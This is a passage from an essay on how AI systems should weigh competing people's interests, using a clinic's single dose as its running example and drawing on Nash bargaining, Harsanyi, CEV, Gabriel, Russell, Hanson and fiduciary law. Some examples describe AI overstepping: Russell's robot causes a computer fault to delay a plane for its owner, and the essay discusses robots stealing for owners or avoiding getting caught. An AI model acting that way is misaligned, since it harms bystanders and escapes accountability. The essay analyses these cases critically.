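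Under Nash's rule, a person can gain by pretending to be spiteful. If Ben and Carl are bargaining alone and Ben falsely claims a care weight of −0.5 for Carl, his reported gain is 10p − 6(1 − p). The product of the two reported gains is then highest at p ≈ 0.69, so the lie raises Ben's chance of getting the dose from 50 to 69 per cent. Carl can do the same. If each claims to hate the other's gain more than he wants his own, no lottery is acceptable to both, and the dose is wasted.

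People can also change how much support they have without lying. Under the plain sum, one fond aunt was enough to win Ben the dose. Under majority voting, a new friend who only slightly preferred him would be enough, because each friend gets a full vote. Under Nash's rule, nine such friends would raise his chance against Carl to 10/11, if Ana and Dan took no part. Majority voting and Nash's rule therefore reward having many acquaintances more than having a devoted mother. Broad vote budgets create an odder incentive, because people do best when many others love them and they love nobody.

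Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a bargaining rule in 1975 that removes the advantage of having many supporters by giving everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain from a deal. If Dan is left out, Ben and Ana each get a fraction p and Carl gets 1 − p. The rule makes these fractions equal, so p stays at 1/2 however many friends Ben makes. The drawback is that the rule would also require a coin toss between saving five people and saving twenty.

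### When people disagree about the facts

The cases so far involve people who agree about what each option would lead to. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers a system that serves people with different beliefs as well as different wants. A policy is efficient if every other policy that looks better to one person looks worse to another, when each judges by their own beliefs.

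Their example is two people, Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each now expects

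0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

Both prefer this bet, but no robot that gives their utilities fixed weights can deliver it. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient system must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and then weight them by

starting weight × probability the person's beliefs gave to what the system has since observed

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, so Alice now counts nine times as much as Bob. If two people have the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights never changes, and fixed weights are enough.

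A promise of equal weight may therefore hold only at the start. Suppose Ben and Carl disagree about how well a treatment works, and the clinic then sees the results of twenty patients. If Ben's beliefs gave each actual result a probability of 0.6 and Carl's gave it 0.5, Ben's weight is now 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times Carl's. Carl needs the medicine as much as before, and he may not have known that his weight depended on how well he predicted the results.

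Whether this is fair depends on who the principals are. Critch and Russell were thinking partly of rival countries that might race to build separate AI systems if a shared one looked unattractive. Both sides would more readily sign an arrangement they expect to be worth 27 than one they expect to be worth 20. Critch and Russell's result also assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs and have stopped changing their minds, which is more plausible for governments with advisers than for patients.

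A clinic has a good reason to keep the weights fixed and accept the inefficiency. Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake. Peitler and Schlag note that some theories of aggregation deal with this by weakening the unanimity condition. The clinic could likewise ignore unanimous preferences that depend on conflicting predictions. A public health service should not give people less medicine because they are bad at forecasting.

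### The rules against four tests

A designer might want a rule that does not penalise altruists, gives malice no power, counts how strongly people feel, and is hard to game. The table includes a sum that counts only personal preferences, because filtering out the rest changes the results on the first two criteria. The clinic could also filter preferences before using one of the other rules. With only Ben's and Carl's own stakes left, an equal vote is a tie and Nash's rule leads to a coin toss.

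| Rule | Altruists not penalised | Malice powerless | Intensity counted | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | No, Primus counts for less than his siblings | No, Dan's grudge decides the case | Yes | No, exaggeration pays |
| Sum of personal preferences only | Yes | Yes | Yes, for people's own stakes | No, patients can exaggerate their own gains |
| Range rescaling for each decision | Depends on the options | No, a faint grudge gets a full vote | No, when there are two options | Yes with two options, no with more |
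| Range rescaling over all possible options | No, the penalty grows to 24 per cent | No, but a faint grudge counts for little | Partly, relative to each person's range | No, extreme scores pay |
| Variance rescaling over all possible options | No, the penalty is about 11 per cent | No, but a faint grudge counts for little | Partly, relative to each person's spread | Only if nobody can guess the leading options |
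| Nash bargaining, where no deal means no dose | No, kindness can cost Ben his chance | No, a faint grudge is a veto | Not for a single dose, partly when people can trade | No, faked spite and threats pay |

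## Using people's moral judgements instead of their wants

Each of these rules combines what people want. A designer could instead ask people what they think is right and combine those answers. Ana wants the clinic to treat Ben, but she might also say that a public clinic should treat whoever would benefit most. A system that acted on that judgement would not have to measure her love for Ben or decide whether to filter it out.

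Harsanyi drew the distinction behind this proposal in 1955. A person's *subjective preferences* are what she actually prefers, for whatever reason. Her *ethical preferences* are what she prefers when she takes an impartial view of everyone affected. Ana's wish for Ben to get the dose is subjective, even though it isn't selfish.

Harsanyi saw ethical preferences as each person's own attempt to work out what is best for society, by imagining an equal chance of being anyone. He did not add these preferences up to find the answer. Adding them up conflicts with Dworkin's filter, which removes people's moral views about how others should fare.

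### Asking for a rule

Suppose the clinic asks all four people what rule it should follow for every patient, and all four say it should treat whoever would gain most. Carl then gets the dose. Neither Dan's grudge nor Ana's love has any effect, because a rule for every patient can't mention Ben. Ben would also gain no advantage if twenty more relatives moved to town.

People's moral judgements can depend on whether they are asked what they should do themselves or what an institution should do. In the global survey that Cappelen and colleagues analysed, asking people to do what they thought morally right hardly reduced their favouritism, but they were still imagining that they had earned the money and could choose who got it. Ana can honestly answer "Ben" if the clinic asks what would be right for her to do, and "Carl" if it asks what a clinic should do.

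Other evidence suggests that people's answers depend on the role they imagine. *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006) reports a questionnaire experiment comparing how people rank risky money payoffs with how they rank income distributions. Harsanyi's approach assumes that the same principles govern both, but the answers differed systematically, whatever the respondents' cultural background. A designer therefore can't learn people's ethical preferences just by asking which gambles they would take.

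A general rule can also hide a partial motive. If Ben is younger than Carl, Ana may sincerely come to believe that the young should go first. If Ben has waited longer, she may decide that waiting time matters most. The clinic can reduce this problem by asking people before they know who will be ill.

Goodin and K. W. S. Roberts gave a reason in 1975 to expect people in a large electorate to vote on moral grounds. According to Wikisum's *Goodin and Roberts*, they argued that one vote among many hardly affects the result, so a voter can do little for her own interests and is free to vote for what she thinks is right. The summary also includes the objection that her vote does equally little for her moral aims.

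Suppose Ana's vote has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the clinic's rule. Her 5 units of concern for Ben are then worth only 0.005 when she votes. If she cares about fairness only for its results, the value she places on those results shrinks by the same factor, and the objection is correct. But she may also value voting according to her conscience, and she gets that satisfaction whichever rule wins. If it is worth 0.01 to her, the argument works, and she will vote for the fair rule even though Ben could lose his treatment. If the clinic consulted only four people, her vote would be far more likely to decide the rule, and 0.01 would not be enough to outweigh her concern for Ben.

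This gives designers a reason to ask many people about general rules rather than ask Ana about Ben. But people who give up almost nothing by voting for a noble rule may not be willing to live under it.

### Moral views that leave people out

Harsanyi at first expected everyone's ethical preferences to agree, which would make them society's preferences too. Kaneko and Nzitat (2007), in *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi's Preference Utilitarianism*, suggest that he later made the weaker claim that each person's ethical preferences are only their own. Kaneko and Nzitat therefore distinguish private preferences, personal ethical preferences and social preferences, as the economist Pattanaik had proposed.

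In their model, the people who form ethical preferences are ordinary members of society. They may know little about others, or believe things that are false. It would be natural, Kaneko and Nzitat think, for such a person to take only relatives or neighbours seriously and ignore everyone else. Under assumptions close to Harsanyi's, a person's ethical utility then has the form

(sum of the utilities of people she counts in favour) − (sum of the utilities of people she counts against)

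The mathematics doesn't require her to count everybody, and anyone she ignores appears in neither sum. The utilities are the ones she imagines other people have, on a scale she chooses.

Suppose we add up the moral views of the four people in the treatment example, and some of those views leave people out:

| Whose moral view | Who counts in it | If Ben gets the dose | If Carl gets the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
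| Ana | Only her family | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | Everyone | 10 | 12 |
| Carl | Everyone | 10 | 12 |
| Dan | Everyone except Ben | 0 | 12 |
| Total | | 30 | 36 |

Carl wins. But if Ben's aunt moves to town and shares Ana's view, Ben wins 40 to 36. This is double counting again, now through moral opinions. A designer who uses moral judgements therefore has to check that they are impartial, and can't assume they are just because people were asked what is "right".

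### What people would want after reflection

One response is to use the judgements people would make if they were wiser. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should start from what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had developed further together. The AI would act where these wishes agree and leave options open where they don't.

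His simplest example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his instruction without helping him, because he wants the diamond.

In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

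Dan's grudge might disappear in the same way. He may learn that Ben never cheated him, or he may already wish he were less bitter. Yudkowsky adds that the process should include only the desires a person would want it to include. Dan would then remove the grudge himself, which is more attractive than having a company decide that it is malicious. Yudkowsky considered telling the AI to develop people's compassion but not their hatred, but preferred to have that choice depend on people's own wish to be better. The method would still count Dan's grudge if, after careful thought, he was glad to have it.

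Better information could change Ana's mind too. She may be wrong about how ill Ben is, and she has never met Carl. If she had known Carl for years, her care weight for him might rise from 0 to some number c. She would then prefer him to have the dose if

12c > 0.5 × 10

which means c must be above about 0.42. She could still love Ben more than Carl, so reflection might change her answer without making her impartial.

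There is little reason to expect reflection to remove Ana's love itself. Fred wanted to be rid of his hatred, but Ana would probably be horrified by a version of herself who no longer put her son first. If she wishes she were an even more devoted mother, reflection could make her more partial. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites David Hume's view that a person could have any aim, even with full information and good reasoning about how to achieve it. Kant and Parfit thought we can also use reason to work out which aims to have, but even philosophers who share that belief disagree about which aims those are.

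Commenters on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* had a similar disagreement. One expected that people's aims would no longer conflict violently once they had time to reflect and learn. Another replied that the proposal has to work as a bargain as well as an act of kindness, because anyone who expects to lose from the AI has a reason to shut it down. A mother who still loves her son after reflecting could be one of those people.

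Yudkowsky wanted wishes to be weighed by their strength and clarity, not by a simple majority vote. A strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused wish of 60 per cent, and stopping something should require less agreement than bringing it about. Under these rules, parents' wishes for their own children would not add up to an instruction about who gets a dose, because each parent names a different child. They might well add up to a firm refusal of any future in which parents may not favour their children. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky made these rules optional because he feared they would make it too hard for people to replace a poor starting design.

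Reflection could also leave people worse than we hope. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20 per cent of people would turn out nice. The rest might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, or vote to exclude the 20 per cent. He refused to prevent this by writing a list of rights into the AI, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values. He allowed an off switch instead, perhaps controlled by a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and can only say yes or no.

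He imagined this judge looking at "weeping and bereft parents" and reading wise philosophical justifications for what had happened to them. The judge would have to decide whether the parents' grief showed that the process had failed or only that they had an attachment wiser people would give up, and anyone who could decide that reliably would have little need for the process.

Yudkowsky thought that people should not treat one another this way. Someone who claims to act on a friend's deeper wishes should stop where the friend would no longer readily agree. A clinic's system should stop there too, because if it told Ana that a wiser Ana would give the dose to Carl, she could not check whether that was true.

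### When wise advisers disagree

*Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) examines a related philosophical idea, that moral facts depend on what a group of ideal advisers would prefer, where the advisers are rational, well informed and impartial. On some accounts, the group includes an idealised version of everyone alive. If the advisers all had the same preferences, there would be no need for a rule to combine them.

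The philosopher Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would agree, because a rational desire must have a justification that others can recognise. Adler finds this convincing only if the justification must not refer to the person who has the desire. He imagines a woman called Sarah who sets aside her own place in society and still wants much higher taxes for the sake of equality, even if total well-being falls. She wants this because equality fits the values she and her parents have always held. Another adviser with a different upbringing could be just as rational and impartial but prefer higher total well-being. So at the clinic, some impartial advisers might treat Carl because he would gain more, while others might treat Ben because he is worse off.

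Adler starts with conditions much like Arrow's, including independence, but he gives all advisers equal weight and lets the final ranking leave some options incomparable. If there are at least three options and the advisers might disagree in any way, only one rule meets these conditions, which he calls the *Unanimity Rule*. It applies the pooling rule for judgements of well-being to moral views. Two options are incomparable unless every adviser agrees that one is at least as good as the other.

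Suppose nine advisers rank three rules for the clinic:

| Number of advisers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Greatest gain | Worst off first | Lottery |
| 3 | Lottery | Worst off first | Greatest gain |
| 2 | Worst off first | Lottery | Greatest gain |

The Unanimity Rule can't rank any of these, because the advisers disagree about every pair. Under majority voting, "worst off first" beats "greatest gain" by 5 to 4 and the lottery by 6 to 3. Borda count, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, gives "worst off first" 11 points and the others 8 each. Ben is worse off than Carl, so Ben would get the dose under both methods.

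Majority voting works here because we can arrange the rules in a line, with greatest gain at one end, worst off first in the middle and the lottery at the other end, so that each adviser likes a rule less the further it is from their favourite. Majority votes then can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Adler accepts that disagreement may be limited for some questions, since no sane adviser would prefer a world with more tortured babies to an otherwise identical world with fewer. But he also thinks the same pattern of rankings should always give the same result, whatever the subject. If that is right, and unlimited disagreement is possible on enough other questions, the Unanimity Rule applies everywhere.

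He sees that this may leave too many questions unanswered. Like Greaves and Lederman, he thinks the most plausible remedy is to drop independence, as Borda count does. He is more doubtful about adding up how strongly the advisers feel. He says it would be odd to tell someone to give to Oxfam instead of Greenpeace because this would make a bigger difference to his "moral satisfaction". He also thinks we ordinarily call things morally better or worse without assigning them degrees of goodness.

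That last claim seems too strong, since most people would say that torturing 100,000 babies is much worse than torturing ten, not just worse. Comparing the strength of two people's moral convictions is harder to defend. Adding up those strengths would give the most influence to whoever felt most strongly, but feeling strongly about a moral question is not evidence of being right about it.

### When everyone agrees to put their own children first

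Agreement can cause trouble as well. Suppose Carl has a mother too, called Vera, and everyone in town, after reflecting for as long as they like, accepts the moral rule that each parent should put their own children first.

This rule passes a test Yudkowsky set for advice about AI. He imagined someone called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky said he would delete an adviser's own name from any advice before reading it, so Dennis would have to recommend a general policy. "Treat Ben" fails the test, but "each parent should put their own children first" contains no names to delete.

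Even so, the rule is agent-relative. Under it, Ana should get the dose for Ben, and Vera should get it for Carl. The mothers agree about morality and neither is mistaken, so more reflection won't resolve the conflict, and a system that serves both of them still has no single aim.

If a designer gave the system the aim of getting as many parents as possible to put their children first, it would be following a different morality from the one people agreed on. Under the rule they agreed on, each father should look after his own child, but this aim would let the system draw one father away from his daughter so that two other fathers could look after theirs. The aim also wouldn't determine who should get the dose, because both mothers are already doing everything they can.

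The shared rule can guide a common agent when there is something to trade. Suppose Ana has a medicine that would be worth 10 to her son Ben but 12 to Vera's son Carl, and Vera has one that would be worth 10 to Carl but 12 to Ben. Each son gains 10 if the mothers treat their own sons, but 12 if they swap medicines. Parfit used cases like this to argue that ordinary morality can defeat its own aims. A system that served both mothers should arrange the swap, even though each medicine would then go to the other woman's child.

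With only one dose there is nothing to swap, so the designer has to ask people what an agent with no children of its own should do. Their answer may be quite different from what they think a parent should do. Parents at a football match cheer for their own children but expect the referee to be impartial. They would be annoyed if the referee were as partial as they are, and this is not inconsistent. People can likewise believe that a mother should favour her son and that a clinic should treat all children impartially.

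### Principles that people with different moralities can accept

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, thinks we should look for principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair, instead of looking for the one true morality. He argues that even if we found the true morality, we could not expect to persuade everyone of it, because reasonable people disagree about how to live. An AI built on a single moral doctrine would then impose it on people who reject it. He discusses three ways to find fair principles.

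The first is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, Rawls's term for agreement on a principle among people who have different reasons for accepting it. A utilitarian might want the clinic to ignore family ties because more people would then get well. Ana might accept the same principle because she fears that a better-connected family would otherwise take Ben's place. Both could also agree to let parents spend their own money on their children, the utilitarian because it usually works well and Ana because she thinks she owes it to Ben.

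Gabriel's main candidate for a worldwide consensus is human rights. Rights not to suffer violence have wide support but give an AI little guidance about what to do. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support, and a right to health care doesn't settle which of two patients should get a clinic's only dose. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found that they were converging on five principles, including justice and fairness. But the guidelines differed on what these principles meant, and many came from companies and rich countries. A partial person and an impartial one could both promise to be fair and still disagree about Ben.

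The second method is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which hides people's moral beliefs from them as well as their place in society. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, a woman behind this veil doesn't know whether she believes in special duties to family. She would have good reason to reject a clinic that favours well-loved patients, since she might be Carl. She would also have reason to reject a ban on favouring one's own children at home, since she might be someone for whom life under that ban would hardly be worth living.

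Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil of ignorance might require AI to give the greatest benefit to the worst off. Applied to the whole world, this would require an AI to help the world's poorest people to count as aligned. That result is very impartial, and many parents would object to it once they knew who they were. Gabriel says that a real consensus must last after people have seen the principles in practice.

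Gabriel's third method is to ask the public, through discussion and voting. In one proposal he describes, people would approve an AI's basic "constitution" and leave lower-level rules to the system. A vote gives everyone an equal say and makes the result legitimate in a way that a philosopher's argument can't. It also again raises Arrow's problem and the question of who may vote. He adds that past societies accepted serious injustices, so it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to today's morality.

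If designers consult the public about partiality, they should ask separately whether people may use their own resources to favour those close to them, and whether a public system may favour anyone. A single question about putting family first would mix the two, so even if a large majority agreed, the clinic would not know what to do.

Suppose the town, including Ana, votes for "greatest gain". A year later Ben falls ill, and she begs the clinic to make an exception for him. She may still support the rule, and few people would think less of her for asking. But Carl is relying on that rule, so the clinic should refuse her.

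## Loyal personal assistants and impartial shared systems

The clinic can refuse to make an exception for Ben, but Ana can still ask her own AI assistant to help with the appeal. This suggests dividing the roles so that personal assistants favour their users, within rules that protect other people, and shared systems such as the clinic's favour nobody.

### A robot that delays planes and a robot that leaves

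The division is attractive because a purely loyal machine and a purely impartial one both seem to fail. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) illustrates this with Harriet and her robot, Robbie. In one story, Robbie serves only Harriet's preferences. Harriet has forgotten her wedding anniversary and agreed to meet the secretary-general that evening. Robbie arranges a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane so that Harriet can go to dinner.

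A loyal robot need not be selfish. If Harriet cared about the other passengers, Robbie would not interfere with the plane, and an assistant loyal to the retired teacher would help her send money to her malaria charity. The danger comes from owners who are indifferent to other people or enjoy hurting them.

One remedy is to make owners liable for whatever their robots do, as many American states do with dogs that bite. Russell thinks Robbie would then avoid getting caught. Even a robot that never broke the law could be intolerable. It might push in at the supermarket checkout, or walk past someone having a heart attack because Harriet's ice cream was melting. People don't exploit many such loopholes, partly because they understand the morality behind the rules and partly because they aren't clever enough to find them. If millions of loyal robots were looking for loopholes, legislators would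 need new laws every day.

In the other story, Robbie gives everyone's needs equal weight. Harriet comes home hungry after working through lunch, and Robbie tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Russell calls this the *Somalia problem*. Nobody would buy such a robot, so no company would build one, and the people in Somalia would be no better off.

Russell tentatively suggests that Robbie should have some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps depending on how much she paid for him. If society wants him to help other people too, it may have to compensate her.

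### Why extra weight is not enough

In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson points out that any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal for her. Suppose cooking dinner does Harriet 1 unit of good, and Robbie could do 50 units of good in Somalia in the same time. He would stay to cook only if he gave her gains more than 50 times the weight of other people's. But at a weight of 51, he would also commit any theft that harmed other people less than 51 times as much as it benefited Harriet.

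This is the problem Kagan found in Scheffler's formula, and the remedy is again a separate rule against harming people. In the comments on Hanson's review, one person claimed that a penalty for harming others amounts to a large weight on helping them. Another correctly replied that a machine can measure losses and gains from the status quo and treat them differently. If Robbie counted every loss he causes and ignored every gain he fails to bring about, he would neither steal nor leave for Somalia.

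Robbie would still walk past the heart attack victim, because he didn't cause the heart attack. Designers could add a duty to help when the owner would lose little by it. But Harriet also loses little by making her own dinner, so if the duty applied at any distance, as Singer's principle does, Robbie would leave to help people in Somalia. A duty limited to nearby emergencies would keep him at home. That duty is hard to defend as a basic moral principle, but it is roughly what people already expect of one another.

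Hanson also thinks Russell's worry assumes that only Harriet has an advanced robot. He argues that if nearly everyone had one, the other robots would watch Robbie and cooperate to discourage cheating, so smart robot servants would cause no more trouble than smart human ones. That is plausible at the checkout, where every robot in the queue can see what happened, but less reassuring when a theft leaves no trace or someone's robot is much less capable than Robbie.

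### Two parents who would both prefer a common agent

In the earlier case, adapted from Parfit, Ana and Vera each helped her own son more by swapping medicines. Two loyal assistants might miss such a swap. Suppose each mother's assistant can provide 1 unit of help to her own son or 2 units to the other woman's son.

| | Vera's assistant helps Carl | Vera's assistant helps Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant helps Ben | Ben 1, Carl 1 | Ben 3, Carl 0 |
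| Ana's assistant helps Carl | Ben 0, Carl 3 | Ben 2, Carl 2 |

Ben gets 1 more if Ana's assistant helps him, whatever Vera's assistant does. Likewise, Carl gets 1 more if Vera's assistant helps him, whatever Ana's does. So if the two loyal assistants choose separately, each son gets 1. If a single agent served both mothers, each son would get 2, so each mother does better for her own son by handing the decision to an agent that doesn't favour him.

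The assistants could also remain loyal and make a deal in which each helps the other woman's son on condition that the other assistant does the same. The deal would have to be enforceable, since each assistant would do better still by breaking it after the other had kept it. A common agent avoids that problem, but a reliable contract between the assistants would work just as well.

The argument fails when only one side has something to give. If Vera's assistant can't help anyone, a common agent that maximised the total would take 1 unit from Ben to give 2 to Carl, and Ana would have no reason to agree. The argument also fails for the clinic's single dose.

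A common agent works again if the mothers choose it before they know which one of them will have a chance to help. Suppose a coin toss will decide. With loyal assistants, each son can expect half of 1 unit, or 0.5. With a common agent, each can expect half of 2 units, or 1. Both mothers should sign up before the toss, although the one who wins it will regret having signed. A shared system therefore needs people to commit in advance, and those who already know they will have more to give may refuse.

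### Which systems people would adopt

Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2020), in *Norms for Beneficial A.I*, simulated what might happen if people could choose between selfish and impartial AI. Five hundred simulated people met in pairs and each chose one of four actions. A randomly generated table determined what each person gained or lost. People without AI saw this table with errors, while an AI system had the true numbers and could predict what an unaided person would do.

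A selfish system chose whatever paid its owner most against an unaided person, while a utilitarian one chose whatever gave the two people the highest combined payoff. People tended to copy those richer than themselves, but they could get an AI system only if their wealth was at least 37, a quarter of the average in a population without AI.

At the start, 90 per cent of people had no AI, and the rest were split equally among four types of AI. By the end, 54 per cent had selfish AI and 46 per cent had none. The table compares this outcome with three others. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same wealth.

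| | Average wealth without AI | Average wealth with AI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 149 | – | 0.17 |
| All four types available | −104 | 370 | 0.88 |
| Only "human conscious" AI available | 172 | 168 | 0.15 |
| Everyone has utilitarian AI | – | 378 | 0.08 |

People would be richest on average if they all used utilitarian AI. Even the owners of selfish systems, who had 370, would have had 378. But the population of 500 never stuck with utilitarian AI, because it faced the same problem as the two mothers. A utilitarian system accepts a loss for its owner whenever the other person gains more, so others do well at the owner's expense. Owners notice this and give the system up. Fernandes and colleagues explain that a single person without AI could be enough to make a whole population of utilitarian users abandon it.

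Making the systems free removed most of the inequality, because nobody was too poor to get one. Almost everyone then chose selfish AI. Average wealth was about 150, hardly more than with no AI, because equally capable systems wasted much of their ability countering one another.

The "human conscious" system comes closest to a loyal assistant bound by rules. It records what unaided people have gained from dealing with it and compares this with what they would have gained from dealing with another person. If they have done at least as well, it looks for actions that benefit its owner; otherwise, it looks for actions that benefit the person it is dealing with. When this was the only type available, about 40 per cent of people adopted it, and both adopters and non-adopters ended up richer than they would have been without AI. When selfish systems were also available, they outcompeted it. Fernandes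 and colleagues conclude that such limits on loyalty require regulation.

The exact percentages don't mean much. The simulated people have no courts or reputations, cannot refuse a bad deal, and choose AI only for their own benefit, which the retired teacher would not do. Real people would probably avoid someone whose assistant kept cheating them. But a buyer comparing two assistants still has a reason to prefer the one that concedes less often, and companies have a reason to sell it.

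### One client or several

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two aims that people often confuse when they call an AI system "aligned". A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on other people. It has *social alignment* if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects.

They give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network and finds that it also increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. Likewise, if Harriet is indifferent to the harm Robbie causes by delaying planes, Robbie is directly aligned with her but not socially aligned.

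Korinek and Balwit ask only that a socially aligned system not contradict the rankings on which people generally agree. It does not need a complete ranking of society's options, which Arrow's theorem makes hard to get. Nearly everyone in town would rather see the clinic treat somebody than let the dose expire. If they disagree about whether to treat Ben or Carl, the system could treat either man and still meet this requirement. Someone would still have to choose a rule, and Korinek and Balwit see settling such conflicts as a central task of AI governance.

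Their test can also allow partiality. When two companies compete, each company's AI may take customers from the other. Most societies allow this as long as the companies obey the law and consumers benefit. Similarly, people could agree to let Ana's assistant search harder for a good doctor for Ben than for anyone else.

The law already has separate standards for agents with one client and agents with several. A *fiduciary*, such as a lawyer, doctor or trustee, holds power on another person's behalf and owes that person loyalty and care. The law imposes these duties because clients depend on the fiduciary's expertise and cannot write a contract that covers everything the fiduciary might do. Both are usually true of people who rely on an AI system. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) explains how to build systems that meet these duties.

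In this legal sense, loyalty protects the client mainly from the agent's own interests. Suppose Ana's assistant recommends a pharmacy because the pharmacy pays the company that made the assistant. That would be disloyal to Ana even if Carl and everyone else were unaffected. Russell worries about assistants that harm other people by serving their users too well. Rules for assistants need to prevent that, and also to stop assistants from putting their makers' interests ahead of their users'.

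A trustee with several beneficiaries also has a duty of impartiality. As Benthall and Shekman describe it, this duty allows the trustee to give more to one beneficiary than another, as long as neither self-interest nor favouritism affects the balance. Company directors have a similar duty, and can adjust how much weight they give to different classes of shareholders as circumstances change.

Under this duty, the clinic's system could treat Carl because he would gain more, or Ben because he is worse off. It could not favor Ben on the grounds that his mother knows the director. The duty rules out much the same reasons that Goodin wants officials to set aside, but it does not determine which of the remaining reasons should take priority.

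In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generalise this idea. They argue that the people with a stake in a system should negotiate norms suited to its social role, and that the system should follow those norms instead of simply maximising the preferences of its user or of humanity. Ana's assistant and the clinic's system can then give different answers about Ben without either malfunctioning, just as a lawyer and a judge can disagree about a case while both do their jobs properly.

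This seems right, but it is easier to apply to systems with a single job. Lawyers and trustees have clear roles because courts and professions have spent centuries working them out. A general-purpose assistant may be asked to act as a lawyer, a nurse and a salesman on the same day. Benthall and Shekman want designers to limit a fiduciary system to a particular context and identify its principals before working out those principals' interests, which is hard for a company that sells one assistant for everything.

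### What two developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants its general-purpose assistant, Claude, to help the people it works with or for, as well as society, without acting unethically or deceptively. It compares this to a person who has good values and is extremely good at their job. Such a person would help Ana write a persuasive appeal but would not forge a medical report for her. The web version adds that Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models, and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A system that allocates medicine might well need different rules.

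OpenAI calls its equivalent document the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a version organised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling this value the foundation of its approach. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

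Other people's interests come in mainly through two of the remaining values, minimising harm and care. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A model with these values is close to a loyal assistant under rules, because the user sets the task and other people's interests limit how the model may carry it out.

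Such principles are easiest to apply when they all support the same answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that several considerations already settle many of the new version's new examples, so these examples don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. If Ana asks her assistant to hide the fact that Ben's condition has improved, honesty and concern for Carl both count against it. The case is harder if she asks for the strongest letter that is entirely true, and the letter is likely to win Ben a dose that would do Carl more good. A good lawyer would write it, and an assistant probably should too, provided that Carl has someone to write for him and the clinic doesn't rely on letters alone.

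### When some people have better assistants

Suppose the clinic treats whoever would gain most, and estimates each patient's gain from a written application. Ana's expensive assistant presents Ben's medical history so well that the clinic's estimate for him rises from 10 to 13. Carl has no assistant and fills in the form himself, so his estimate stays at 12. The clinic's system then gives Ben the dose without favouring anybody. If Carl had an equally good assistant that raised his estimate by 3, he would get the dose, by 15 to 13.

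Courts have the same problem when one side can afford a better lawyer, and many countries pay for poor defendants' lawyers. The clinic could lend every patient an assistant of the same quality. It would be simpler, though, for the clinic's own system to examine both medical histories with equal care. Ana's assistant could still point out mistakes, but the quality of its writing would matter much less.

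Most of what assistants do involves no impartial institution, such as a clinic, that could offset their loyalty to their users. Better assistants will find their users better jobs, schools and flats, often ahead of people with worse assistants. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want a few people to hold most of AI's benefits or control. Wide access helps, but the best systems may remain expensive. Russell's suggestion that Robbie's loyalty might depend on his price would increase the inequality, because rich owners would get more loyalty as well as more skill. It would be fairer to let people pay for a more capable assistant but set the same limits on what every assistant may do to others.

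Equal assistants would not guarantee equal benefits either. Fernandes and colleagues also modelled two groups whose members cooperate with their own group and act against the other. Everyone gets the same AI, which helps them make fewer mistakes. If the groups start with equal error rates and the larger one has a share b of the population, the two groups' gains from AI are in the ratio

(larger group) / (smaller group) = (2b + 1) / (3 − 2b)

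With b at 0.8, this is 2.6/1.4, so each member of the majority gains almost twice as much as each member of the minority. The assistants are equally loyal to everyone, but members of the majority have more people to cooperate with. Fernandes and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators might forbid AI systems to adopt their users' hostility to other groups. Such a rule would be stricter than one against breaking the law, and would require assistants to apply some of the filters discussed earlier.

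### Where the shared rules begin

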